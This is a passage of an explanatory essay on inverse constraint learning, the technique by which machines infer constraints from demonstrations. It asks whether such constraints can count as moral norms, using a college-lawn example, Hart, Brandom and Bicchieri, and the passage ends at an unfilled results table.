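# Whether constraints inferred from behaviour can function as moral norms

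## What is a constraint inferred from behaviour?

A constraint inferred from behaviour is a restriction that a computer program attributes to people or machines after observing how they act. The program assumes what they were trying to achieve and works out which actions would have served that aim best. If they repeatedly passed up a better option, the program infers that something ruled it out. Engineers developed the technique mainly for robots and self-driving cars, which have to stay within limits that nobody has written down in full. Some also hoped to use it to teach machines ethics, because people often forgo things that would benefit them but that they think are wrong. A moral norm is a standard by which conduct can be correct or mistaken, and its claim on people is meant to rest on moral reasons. Whether an inferred constraint can function as a moral norm depends first on what the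 program computes.

### From rewards to constraints

The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting rewards. A task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (such as where a walker stands), a set of actions available in each state (such as a step north or east), the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, and a reward, a number attached to taking an action in a state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a rule for choosing actions is a policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that collects the most reward, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with trajectories and looks for the reward that would explain them. The textbook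 *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with plain copying, in which a program learns to turn right at a particular intersection because the expert turned right there. A recovered reward has a better chance of carrying over to intersections the expert never saw.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. Constraint inference avoids part of this problem by fixing the reward in advance. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) distinguishes inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers the reward of an expert who acts without constraints, from inverse constraint learning, which takes the reward as known and recovers the constraint. The reward that the learner assumes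 before it adds any constraint is the nominal reward. A demonstration is a recorded course of behaviour from which the learner infers something, and the demonstrator is whoever produced it.

### The maximum-likelihood method

Suppose a lawn lies between a gate and a library door. Walking straight across has a reward of -2, and following the paved path round the edge has a reward of -4, where the numbers can be read as minutes lost. Ten people arrive at the gate, and all ten take the path. Intuitively, since they passed up the higher reward, some restriction must have kept them off the lawn. Glen Chou and colleagues built a method on this reasoning in 2018, but it had no principled way to rank the many restrictions that might explain why people avoided something. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) introduced a principled way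 to rank them.

Their constraint is a set $C$ of state-action pairs, and its effect is to delete options. If $A_s$ is the set of actions open in state $s$, then under the constraint the set shrinks to

$$A_s^C = A_s \setminus \{a : (s,a) \in C\}.$$

A constraint can rule out a place, an action wherever it occurs, or any feature of the environment, such as grass. If a constraint leaves a state with no actions, the method also deletes the actions that lead to that state, and keeps working backwards until there are no more to delete.

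Next comes an assumption about the demonstrators. They aim at reward but imperfectly, and the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its total reward $R(\xi)$:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}.$$

$Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the trajectories that remain possible, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula comes from work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues on inverse reinforcement learning, and it is exact only when each action has only one possible result. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. In the lawn example, $e^{R}$ is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, for crossing the lawn and $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, for taking the paved path. An unconstrained walker therefore takes the path with probability 0.018 / (0.135 + 0.018), or about 0.12. The probability that ten independent walkers all take it is 0.12 to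 the tenth power, or about 6 in 10 billion. If a constraint rules out the lawn, the path is the only route left and the same observation has probability 1.

The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. The probability of $N$ independent demonstrations is the product of their $e^{R}$ terms divided by $Z(C)^N$. The demonstrations and the nominal reward are fixed, so the constraint can affect this number only through $Z(C)$, and $Z(C)$ falls by the weight of whatever the constraint excludes. The learner should therefore exclude as much probable behaviour as it can without excluding anything that a demonstrator did:

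$$C^* = \arg\max_{C}\; P(\Xi_C^-) \quad \text{such that no demonstration is in } \Xi_C^-,$$

where $\Xi_C^-$ is the set of trajectories that $C$ makes impossible and $P$ is their probability for an agent without the constraint. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally likely beforehand, so the constraint that makes the data most probable is also the most probable constraint given the data. A rule against walking on the grass starts level with a rule against treading on the third paving stone.

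Applied literally, the rule has an absurd solution, which is to forbid everything that nobody was seen to do. No other constraint makes the demonstrations more likely. Scobee and Sastry consider restricting the search to a set of plausible constraints or penalising size, but choose to add small constraints one at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit too little. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between predicted and observed behaviour, and in their main experiments they stop once an addition reduces the gap by 0.1 or less. If the lawn example had a third route, round the back of the library, with a reward of -9, forbidding the grass would reduce the gap by about 2.1. Forbidding the back route as well would reduce it by only a further 0.007, so the learner would leave that route open, although nobody took it either.

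The method infers a constraint when people pass up something they would otherwise have done, so a ban on something nobody would have wanted to do leaves almost no trace in the data. Scobee and Sastry saw this in a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations. The learner found most of the planted constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that rarely helps an agent whose goal lies to the right. They also tested the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor, and the nominal reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. The learner placed enough constraints in the middle of the obstacle to make walking through it unlikely, but it also placed three on clear floor.

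### "Infeasible or prohibited"

Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviours that the model of the task allows but that would be "infeasible or prohibited" in the real system. Their example is a general-purpose model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, a speed limit may prohibit speeds above 100 km/h, and a weak engine may make accelerations above 4 m/s² infeasible. Both enter the constraint set in the same way, as options deleted from the model.

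This definition is sensible for its purpose, since a route planner needs to know where not to go, but not why. However, a driver who breaks a speed limit can owe somebody an explanation, whereas nobody owes one for failing to exceed the power of an engine, and the definition drops that difference before any data come in. The lawn gives the same set $C$ whether a college statute protects the grass or a foot of water covers it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) contains an example that illustrates the problem, though it wasn't meant to. An expert takes the longer of two bridges because there is a lion on the shorter one. The simulator in which the learner trains contains no lion, but the learner can conclude from the expert's detour that, "for some unknown reason", the short bridge is to be avoided. This conclusion keeps the agent away from the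 lion, but it would have been the same if the bridge had been private property.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) still groups together the "physical and legal constraints" that all drivers share, giving speed limits and lane boundaries as examples. It then represents all of these constraints as impassable water in a grid.

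### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint rules out an option however large the gain, while a soft constraint attaches a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) starts with drivers who break the speed limit in an emergency, which a hard constraint would forbid. When a constraint is violated, the paper's learner subtracts from the nominal reward a penalty "proportional to the gravity of its violation", whose size it estimates from the demonstrations. In the paper's grid worlds, an ordinary step carries a penalty of 4 and a violation a penalty of 50, so an agent maximizing its reward will take up to about a dozen extra steps to avoid a violation.

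A penalty of 5 for crossing the lawn would lower the short route's reward to -7, and walkers would keep to the path about 95 per cent of the time. If the path then flooded and its reward fell to -10, about 95 per cent would cross the grass, whereas under a hard constraint they would all stay on the path.

Another usage defines softness by a budget. Anwar and colleagues require the average total cost of a trajectory to stay within a limit. The constraint is hard if the limit is zero and soft if it is above zero. The two usages permit different things, though they are easy to confuse. Under a penalty, an agent may violate the constraint every day if the gain always outweighs the penalty, whereas a budget allows even a very high-cost act if such acts are rare enough to keep the average within the limit.

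The choice between a ban and a penalty matters most when the learner moves to a new environment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert who always takes a path worth 9 over one worth 10. Either a ban on the first path or a penalty of 1.5 on it would explain this. If the path the expert takes is worth only 8 in another environment, a learner that inferred the ban will still take it, but one that inferred the penalty will switch to the other path, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that folding the constraint into the reward takes less data but may fail to keep behaviour safe in a new environment, where a separately inferred constraint transfers better. Engineers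 tend to count this in favour of hard constraints. It is less obviously a merit if the constraint is supposed to be a norm, because the ban holds even where any sensible person would lift it.

### How the field states and tests the problem now

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the task as using data on experts' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they follow. Most current methods work in a loop. The learner finds the best policy under its present constraint, compares that policy's behaviour with the expert's, and marks as suspect the places that only its own policy visits. It repeats this until the two behaviours match. The survey notes that the problem remains ill-posed even with a known reward, since several different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. The usual remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations. Neural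 networks have replaced the list of forbidden cells. In the method of Anwar and colleagues, a network scores how permissible each state-action pair is, from 0 to 1, which lets the method handle continuous movement.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) applies the original intuition to a learner that knows the reward and sees only demonstrations that respect the constraint. The learner first uses the demonstrations to model how the environment responds to actions. It then alters the expert's actions slightly, simulates the results, and keeps the variants that would have earned more. A short proof justifies treating these as forbidden: if the expert's behaviour was the best that the constraint allowed, any variant that earns more must break the constraint at some step. One walker on the paved path is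 therefore enough to infer that the lawn is forbidden, whereas under the probabilistic method that walk would be only one event with a 12 per cent chance. This inference requires the stronger premise that the walker is a perfect optimiser and the learner has the reward right. Zhang and colleagues do not expect these conditions to hold exactly, so they use the test as a rough filter. In four simulated mazes, the forbidden region they recovered overlapped with the true one by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for the best earlier method they tried. On five simulated robots, their method cut violations by between 35 and 97 per cent relative to that earlier method.

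Shah and colleagues relax a different assumption, that all demonstrators want the same thing. Their six-by-six grid contains grass, rocks and water, and the learner receives twenty unlabelled trajectories, half from agents that like grass and half from agents that like rocks. It sorts the trajectories into groups, estimates each group's preferences, and infers a constraint only where doing so makes the groups' behaviour jointly more likely. This reasoning is attractive because when people with opposed preferences avoid the same thing, the avoidance is harder to explain by their preferences. The learner correctly ruled out the water, but it also ruled out several harmless cells because neither group had a reason to go there.

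Researchers can count such mistakes because they set the constraints themselves. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, so recordings of real drivers cannot show whether a learner has inferred the right ones. Their benchmark therefore adds constraints to the environments and trains artificial experts to obey them. In one task, a simulated robot may not go too far in one direction. The most lifelike tasks use traffic recorded on German motorways, but the researchers again chose the rules to be recovered (stay below 40 metres per second, keep 20 metres from other cars), and the demonstrations come from a trained program that drives among the recorded cars. The demonstrators in these tasks did not hold any of the constraints as norms. A high score shows that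 a learner can recover a restriction of a known form from agents built to respect it. This is a real achievement, but still some way from inferring a population's morals from its conduct.

### Why ethics looked like a natural application

In an early paper, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues wanted machines to follow the "implicit constraints of society", which they said come from regulations, business guidelines, laws, ethical principles, social norms and moral values. Their agent was to observe members of the society at work without ever seeing the rules behind their behaviour. They tested it on the game Pac-Man. The approach is attractive because people leave some constraints unstated. Someone who asks a driver to reach the airport quickly does not add that the driver must not hit pedestrians.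 Anwar and colleagues attribute this to "unwritten and unspoken constraints" that people share and machines lack. They observe that most goals have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that only the first half is easy to write down as a reward.

Even a willing expert would struggle to write down some constraints. As the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues points out, drivers settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to the next car based on traffic, weather, the rules of the road and social norms, and few could state the result as a formula. Glazier and colleagues criticise earlier approaches for requiring someone with expert knowledge of both the domain and the rules to define the ethics in advance. Learning from demonstrations was meant to give machines norms "without the need for expert engineering".

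According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), most work on aligning reinforcement-learning agents with human values pictures an agent that maximises some nonmoral reward under ethical constraints. If morality is a set of limits on the pursuit of other aims, a method that recovers such limits from behaviour seems to recover morality. Some norm-learning researchers have doubted this. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reports the objection that inverse reinforcement learning, though useful, cannot capture the full complexity of ethical behaviour in social settings, where norms change and depend on context.

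## What separates a norm from a regularity?

The learner that watched ten people walk round the lawn infers a set of forbidden places. The set matches their behaviour, since none of them stepped on the grass, but it doesn't establish whether they were following a norm. Philosophers were studying that question long before anyone trained a machine on demonstrations.

### Habits and rules

In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared a group whose members go to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads on entering a church. Both patterns are general, and neither has to be invariable. Hart found three differences. First, a man who keeps his hat on in church meets disapproval, while someone who stays at home on Saturday need not. Second, people, often including the man himself, regard his keeping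 it on as a good reason for the disapproval. Third, at least some members must see baring the head as a standard for the whole group, which Hart called the internal aspect of rules. A habit does not require this, since everyone in the group could go to the cinema on Saturdays without knowing that anyone else did.

Chess players all move the queen in the same way, but they also have views about how anyone should move it, which they express when somebody moves it wrongly. Hart thought people can accept a rule without feeling compelled to follow it, as long as they criticise departures from it, including their own, and admit that such criticism is fair. A group can have a rule even if some members reject it. Hart declined to say how many can do so before the rule lapses, and compared the question to how many hairs a man may have and still be bald.

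Ten people who walk round a college lawn might each do so because they dislike wet shoes. If an eleventh person then crosses the grass, the others will think, at most, that his feet are going to get wet. But if the college has a custom of keeping off the grass, somebody will call out to him, and he will apologise or explain that he is late for an exam. Recordings of the first ten walks would be the same in both cases.

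Hart's criteria for a rule may be slightly too broad. People stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road and scold children who don't, but it would be strange to say they have a rule about it. They just think the edge is dangerous. A constraint learner trained on pedestrians' behaviour would still classify the kerb as forbidden.

### The observer who only records

In the next chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart imagined an observer who studies a group without considering how its members see their own rules. He records what they regularly do and the scoldings and punishments that follow when someone does otherwise. Eventually he can predict both, and can live among them without getting into trouble. But when a traffic light turns red, he can conclude only that the cars will probably stop, just as he might conclude from clouds that it will probably rain.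 To the drivers, the red light is a reason to stop, and another driver's failure to stop is a reason to be angry. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hart, selections from The Concept of Law* (2012) distinguish this observer from a more moderate one, who also does not accept the rule but understands that the drivers do.

A constraint learner has less evidence than either observer. Its demonstrations show people keeping to the path, but they don't show anyone being rebuked for leaving it, because nobody does.

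Hart also distinguished being obliged to do something from having an obligation to do it. A man who hands his money to a gunman is obliged to do so but has no obligation to. An armed guard beside the lawn would produce ten detours as reliably as any custom. Hart used the distinction against theorists who defined an obligation as the likelihood of suffering for disobedience. We can say without contradiction that a man had an obligation to report for military service even though he had bribed the police and ran no risk of punishment. Under their definition, that would be a contradiction. The same objection applies to treating the soft constraints that Glazier and colleagues learn as obligations, because the size of a penalty could be the same whether people fear a fine or think the act is wrong.

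Many rules carry no obligation. Hart gave etiquette and correct speech as examples, and kept the word "obligation" for rules that people enforce through serious pressure because they think social life, or some prized part of it, depends on them. A custom about a lawn is probably closer to etiquette.

### Why a pattern is not yet a norm

In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher of language Robert Brandom argued that some norms must be implicit in what people do before anyone puts them into words. As Salis (2019) explains in *Implicit Norms*, his reason was that people can apply any explicit instruction correctly or incorrectly. If all norms were explicit instructions, each would need another instruction for applying it, without end. For example, "Keep off the grass" leaves it unclear whether the moss between the paving stones counts, and a second instruction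 to settle the matter would itself need applying. Brandom's conclusion is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn norms from behaviour, but he rejected the further view, which he called regularism, that a norm is just a regularity in people's behaviour.

One of his arguments is that regularism leaves no room for mistakes. If the norm is whatever pattern the conduct shows, then conduct that breaks the supposed pattern only shows that the pattern was a different one. The hard constraints of Scobee and Sastry have this property in a strict form, because their method never excludes anything that a demonstrator did. Suppose a thousand people take the path and one crosses the lawn. The learner must now drop its ban on the grass, or limit it to the parts of the lawn that the one walker did not step on. Norms can survive violations, however. People break promises every day, and the norm of keeping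 them remains. A soft constraint would also survive the crossing, but only by treating the few who cross as an expected minority who have committed no fault. An engineer could discard the odd crossing as noise, though deciding which walks are noise already requires some view of what the walkers were supposed to do.

Brandom's other argument is known as the gerrymandering argument. As Kiesselbach (2012) puts it in *Constructing Commitment*, any finite stretch of behaviour fits infinitely many norms, however simple and obvious its regularity looks. Suppose all ten walkers came during term. Their walks fit the pattern of never walking on the grass, but they also fit the pattern of keeping to the path in term and crossing the grass in the vacation. The two patterns have different implications for a walk in August.

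The mathematics of constraint inference does not favour either pattern, since the ten walks have probability 1 under both. A preference for the smallest constraint would select the term-time version, which forbids less. A learner whose model of the world contains no dates would select the permanent ban, because it cannot represent the alternative. In both cases the designer has decided whether the ban applies in August, probably without meaning to.

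The argument goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that a rule seems unable to determine any course of action, because every course of action can be interpreted as following it. Saul Kripke gave the best-known version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defined an operation, "quus", that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All of this person's past calculations fit "quus" as well as "plus", so they cannot show that 68 + 57 ought to come to 125.

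This problem may be harder than the ordinary problem of induction. Scientists also have infinitely many curves to choose from, and they manage by preferring simple ones and collecting more data, but more data may not help to identify a norm. Suppose people do cross the lawn in August. Perhaps the norm always had an exception for the vacation, or perhaps everyone grew slack while the porters were away. Further recordings of people crossing will not decide between these hypotheses, because they can agree about everything people do and still differ about what people should have done.

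### Dispositions and assessments

A defender of regularism can count what people are disposed to do as well as what they have done. In March the walkers already have some disposition about August, which may determine which pattern they are following. This deals with the next case but doesn't account for mistakes. As Kripke pointed out, people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry the one when tired would, on this view, be following a rule of arithmetic on which forgetting is correct. The defender can reply that only dispositions under good conditions count, when people are rested and paying attention. But the obvious reason for choosing those conditions is that people then tend to get things right, and getting things right is what the account was supposed to explain.

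In Brandom's own proposal, one participant in a practice acts and another assesses the action, and the norm lies in how they treat each other's actions. He illustrated this with imaginary creatures, not yet having language, who beat each other with sticks for actions they treat as wrong. Salis discusses Anandi Hattiangadi's objection that Brandom has only replaced a disposition to act with a disposition to punish, and so has not escaped regularism. Salis answers that a sanction is a change in the participants' standing with each other, and that the blows count as a sanction only given their attitudes to each other.

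Kiesselbach presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If the theorist describes the creatures' reactions in neutral terms, the reactions fit infinitely many norms, just as the conduct did. If the theorist describes them as appropriate, the account assumes what it set out to explain. Kiesselbach accepts the second option and argues that the circle is harmless. On this view, people adjust their reactions to one another until they converge, and anyone who calls a reaction appropriate, even a philosopher, is taking part in that adjustment rather than reporting on it from outside. This would probably not satisfy Hattiangadi, since convergence looks like one more regularity unless some convergences count as right. Still, both sides look beyond conduct to the reactions of those who assess it. On Brandom's view, those reactions can also be mistaken. For example, someone who walks round by the path but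 shouts at the gardener for mowing the lawn has got the norm wrong.

### Shared expectations

Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), approached norms from the social sciences. She wanted a definition that would predict when people conform. In her account a social norm is a rule $R$ for a type of situation in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. The lawn qualifies: each walker saves two minutes by crossing it, and if they all cross there is soon no lawn. The rule is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population knows that it exists and applies to such situations, and prefers to conform on two conditions:

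- *Empirical expectations*: the person believes that enough other people conform.
- *Normative expectations*: the person believes that enough other people expect him or her to conform. For some people this is sufficient, while others conform only if they also believe that these people want them to and may reward or punish them.

People prefer to follow a social norm only if others follow it too and would mind if they didn't. In Pittsburgh people wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but nobody's decision to wear one depends on that expectation, so wearing coats is a collective habit. Walkers who keep off the grass only as long as others do, and only because others would mind if they didn't, are following a social norm.

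Unlike regularism, this definition leaves room for violations. Bicchieri allows that a norm can exist even when nobody follows it. If most walkers would keep off provided others did, the norm exists even in a week when they all cross because each believes the rest have stopped keeping off.

Her most striking example is of people who arranged their lives so that a norm would not apply. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers in Uganda, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They also hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share the catch. (Other anthropologists have since disputed much of Turnbull's portrait, but the example would be just as useful if it were invented.) A constraint learner given recordings of the Ik would infer a ban on mending roofs by day, because they worked at night even though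 daylight makes the job easier. No such ban existed. The Ik were avoiding a norm of returning favours, which the learner would probably miss because the recordings would contain hardly any favours.

A learner that sees someone forgo a reward has a clue that the person is following a norm in Bicchieri's sense, since she too holds that social norms often require people to act against their narrow interests. But kind people also forgo rewards. Bicchieri considers the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by exploiting the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. A benevolent player and a player who follows a norm of cooperation may both cooperate, and an observer could not tell them apart. She suggests a second experiment in which the only choice is between exploiting and being exploited. If the loss from being exploited is modest, the benevolent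 player should prefer it, while a player who was only following the norm has no reason to.

The same holds for the lawn. A walker may or may not think that others keep off it, and may or may not think that others mind people walking on it, which gives four combinations of belief. All ten demonstrations come from one of these. To find out whether the walkers' preference is conditional, someone would have to ask what they would do in the other three, or change their beliefs and watch. Constraint inference starts from the absence of an act, and Bicchieri writes that this is usually all we observe of prohibitions in general. She adds that we cannot tell whether a prohibition or something else explains the absence "unless we assess people's beliefs and expectations".

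Bicchieri's account starts with an "ought" that is already present in what the walkers believe about one another. It does not show, and isn't meant to show, how an "ought" could arise from facts that contain none. Her normative expectations concern what people think others have an obligation to do. *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, calls them second-order beliefs that people ought to behave in a certain way. Those beliefs may also be false. Bicchieri describes a community in which most women dislike wearing a veil, but each takes the others' compliance as a sign of religious conviction and so complies herself. Everyone then follows a norm that hardly anyone supports. The gerrymandering problem remains in principle, since an expectation about the lawn could fit as many patterns as the walks did, but in practice one can ask people whether the expectation applies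 in August.

Bicchieri holds that moral norms, unlike social ones, demand a commitment that does not depend, at least in principle, on what others do or expect. She would have reason not to kill people she dislikes even in a place without rules or rights. She concedes that such commitments can give way, citing the recollections of concentration-camp survivors and SS officers. But habits are unconditional too, since she would go on brushing her teeth if everyone else stopped. An experiment that altered the walkers' beliefs about each other would therefore pick out social norms but would not separate habits from moral norms, which differ in the kind of reason behind them. A moral norm may not even need a practice. Waluchow, in *Lessons from Hart*, recalls the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's argument that vegetarians can meaningfully claim that everyone has a duty not to eat meat, although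 nearly every society eats it. Hart accepted the point and limited his theory to conventional rules, which people follow partly because they are generally accepted. Hart also listed formal features that set morality apart from law, including its importance and its immunity to deliberate change, but Cane (2012), in *Morality, Law and Conflicting Reasons for Action*, finds that none clearly does so. If the vegetarians are right, there is a moral norm that a learner could never find by looking for what most people avoid.

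### Two senses of "function as a norm", and six tests

Saying that an inferred constraint functions as a norm can mean two things. It can mean that the constraint guides conduct as the norm would, so that a delivery robot takes the path or crosses wherever a person who accepted the norm would. Hart's recording observer shows how far this can go without any grasp of rules as rules. It can also mean that the constraint is a correct standard, so that anyone who departs from it does wrong and others may rightly object. A constraint that led a robot to reproduce the customs of an unjust society perfectly would function as a norm only in the first sense. The vegetarians' norm, if they are right, is a correct standard even though it guides very few people. Guiding conduct as a norm would does not make a constraint a correct standard, because what people do does not by itself settle what they ought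 to do. A company whose robot must not annoy the college may need only the first sense, but people who hope to teach machines ethics are hoping for both.

The arguments above yield six tests for an inferred constraint.

1. Departures count as mistakes. When somebody crosses the grass, the standard stays where it was and the walker is at fault. A constraint that the learner has to withdraw or reprice after every crossing fails this test.
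2. It supports criticism. A passer-by can appeal to it when telling the walker off, and the walker owes an apology, an excuse or an argument in return. Predicting that the passer-by will be cross is not enough.
3. It reaches new cases. It yields a verdict on August, on bicycles and on the lawn of the college next door, and people who accept the norm would recognise the verdict as theirs.
4. It admits the right exceptions. Bicchieri notes that norms apply to families of situations: a norm of revenge usually lapses if the death was a proven accident, and a norm of returning gifts may not cover a bribe. A walker who sees someone collapse on the lawn should run across it, and a walker who is bored with the path should not.
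5. It is connected to reasons. People keep off so that the grass can grow, or out of consideration for the gardener, and they can say so when someone asks. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a rule is also a reason of a special kind, one that excludes certain other reasons from consideration, such as the two minutes saved.
6. It is morally correct. Suppose that the ten walkers were all women, and that they kept off because the college reserved its lawn for men. A learner might reproduce that norm exactly, down to its exceptions and the reasons that members of the college give for it, and the standard would still be wrong.

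## Can demonstrations tell a norm from a habit or a circumstance?

Suppose it had been raining on the morning when ten people walked from the gate to the library and all took the path. A custom of keeping off the grass would explain what they did, but so would several other things:

- *Norm*: the college has a custom of keeping off the lawn, and the walkers respect it.
- *Wet grass*: the lawn is waterlogged, and crossing it would ruin their shoes.
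- *Habit*: the walkers always go by the path and have stopped thinking about it. Nobody would mind if they crossed the lawn.
- *Dislike*: the walkers hate the feel of grass underfoot, and each would walk an extra twelve minutes to avoid it.

All four give the ten walks a probability of 1, or near enough. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that each explanation gave to that evidence:

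$$\frac{P(\text{norm}\mid\text{walks})}{P(\text{wet}\mid\text{walks})}=\frac{P(\text{walks}\mid\text{norm})}{P(\text{walks}\mid\text{wet})}\times\frac{P(\text{norm})}{P(\text{wet})}.$$

Here the ratio is 1, so the odds do not change. Someone who began by giving each explanation a probability of a quarter should still do so, even after a thousand more walks in the rain. Anyone who has visited an Oxford college will favour the norm from the start, but only because of their experience with other lawns. The ten walks are strong evidence that something keeps people off, and constraint inference is right to conclude this, but they provide no evidence about what it is.

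### A dry day

Dry days provide better evidence because the explanations then predict different behaviour. If wet grass was the only obstacle, walkers on a dry day are unconstrained, and each takes the path with probability 0.12. The probability that five of them all do so is 0.12 to the fifth power, or about 2 in 100,000. Under the other three explanations, it is still about 1. So if five people keep to the path on a dry day, the probability of the wet-grass explanation falls from a quarter to less than 1 in 100,000, while the probabilities of the norm, habit and dislike each rise from a quarter to a third.

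Other comparisons can be set up in the same way. One could follow the same walkers to a public park that has no rule about its grass, or watch newcomers on their first visit to the college. On a dry day, the explanations predict the following:

| Explanation | College lawn | Public park | Newcomers to the college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the college | keep off | cross | cross, unless they know the custom |
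| Wet grass | cross | cross | cross |
| Habit of using this path | keep off | cross | cross |
| Dislike of grass | keep off | keep off | cross, unless they share the dislike |

The park example rules out dislike, but a norm and a habit would still predict the same behaviour, except in newcomers who already know the custom. We would have to ask newcomers whether they know it. It helps a little to make keeping off the grass less convenient. If people still do it when it takes them an extra twenty minutes, a mere habit becomes less likely, because a delay that long usually makes people notice what they are doing. But a strong dislike would then produce the same behaviour as a strong norm.

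The standard method can also mistake a dislike for a constraint. The nominal reward in the lawn example counts only minutes. If the walkers also care how grass feels, that reward is wrong, and the learner will record their taste as a constraint. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) described a version of this problem. When a learner treats a constraint as a penalty, it becomes unclear whether a demonstrator made a movement to avoid the penalty or to get more of what he wanted anyway. They avoided the ambiguity by assuming that the learner already knows what the demonstrator wants. That assumption is reasonable for a robot whose objective an engineer has written, but much less reasonable when the demonstrators are ten strangers.

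### The driver and the tree

What demonstrators avoid depends on their own circumstances, including what they are able to do. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) found that when demonstrators never break a rule, constraint learning generally recovers a constraint that forbids more than the rule does.

Their example is a driver crossing a forest who must not hit a tree. A fast car two metres from the trunk hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking or steering can save it. Control engineers call the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, including the failure itself, a backward reachable tube. (Strictly, it contains every state from which the driver cannot be sure of avoiding the tree if wind and friction do their worst.)

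The central lemma compares a driver who avoids the tree with a driver who avoids the whole tube. Anyone who enters the tube goes on to hit the tree, and the tree is part of the tube, so avoiding either one means avoiding both. The two drivers therefore have the same routes open to them and, if they want the same things, the same best routes. No demonstration can reveal which rule a driver has in mind.

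A further theorem shows that an idealised learner, which forbids every state that only an unconstrained driver would visit, will learn the tube if the demonstrations cover everything outside it. Qadri and colleagues checked this with a simulated car and a round obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. One version of the car could accelerate and turn about twice as hard as the other. In each case the learned region resembled the tube they had calculated separately, and it was larger for the less agile car. They suggest that earlier work missed the difference between the tube and the obstacle because it often used agile systems. A robot that can stop or turn almost at once has a tube hardly bigger than the obstacle.

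This matters when a different agent adopts the constraint. A constraint learned from an agile driver effectively covers only the tree itself, so a clumsier driver can use it and work out its own safe distance. But an agile robot that learns from a clumsy driver will keep the clumsy driver's distance unnecessarily. A robot that is clumsier than its teacher may also be too cautious, because it adds its own margin to the teacher's.

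The same problem can arise with the lawn. Suppose the demonstrators are cyclists, who keep a metre away from the grass in case they wobble. A learner would conclude that the edge of the paving is forbidden, and a robot on foot would avoid it too, although nobody at the college thinks it wrong to walk there. The learned constraint combines a norm about the grass with a fact about bicycles. Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, to learn a constraint from each of several demonstrators with different abilities and keep only the states that all the constraints forbid. If some of the demonstrators were pedestrians who walked along the edge of the paving, the edge would no longer count as forbidden.

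### Sixty-eight candidate norms

A learner could instead start with a list of possible norms and work out which ones people are following. Oldenburg and Tan built such a learner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024). In their simulation, agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly if the agents strip the orchards or let the river get dirty. Three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian") follow a set of norms while a fourth watches them and gathers apples itself for 300 steps.

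The learner has a list of 68 candidate norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. One prohibits stepping onto a square that holds an apple on someone else's property, and another obliges cleaners to clean the river when more than 30 per cent of it is dirty. Each candidate starts with a probability of 5 per cent. The learner works out how an agent would behave if that norm were in force, compares this with what the experienced agents do, and accepts the norm once its probability reaches 95 per cent. It assumes that the other agents know and share the same norms, so it can treat actions that seem to go against their own interests as a sign of a norm.

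In the results below, recall is the share of norms in force that the learner accepted, and precision is the share of accepted norms that were in force. The figures are averages over repeated runs.

| Norms in force | Recall, 75 steps | Recall, 300 steps | Precision, 75 steps | Precision, 300 steps |
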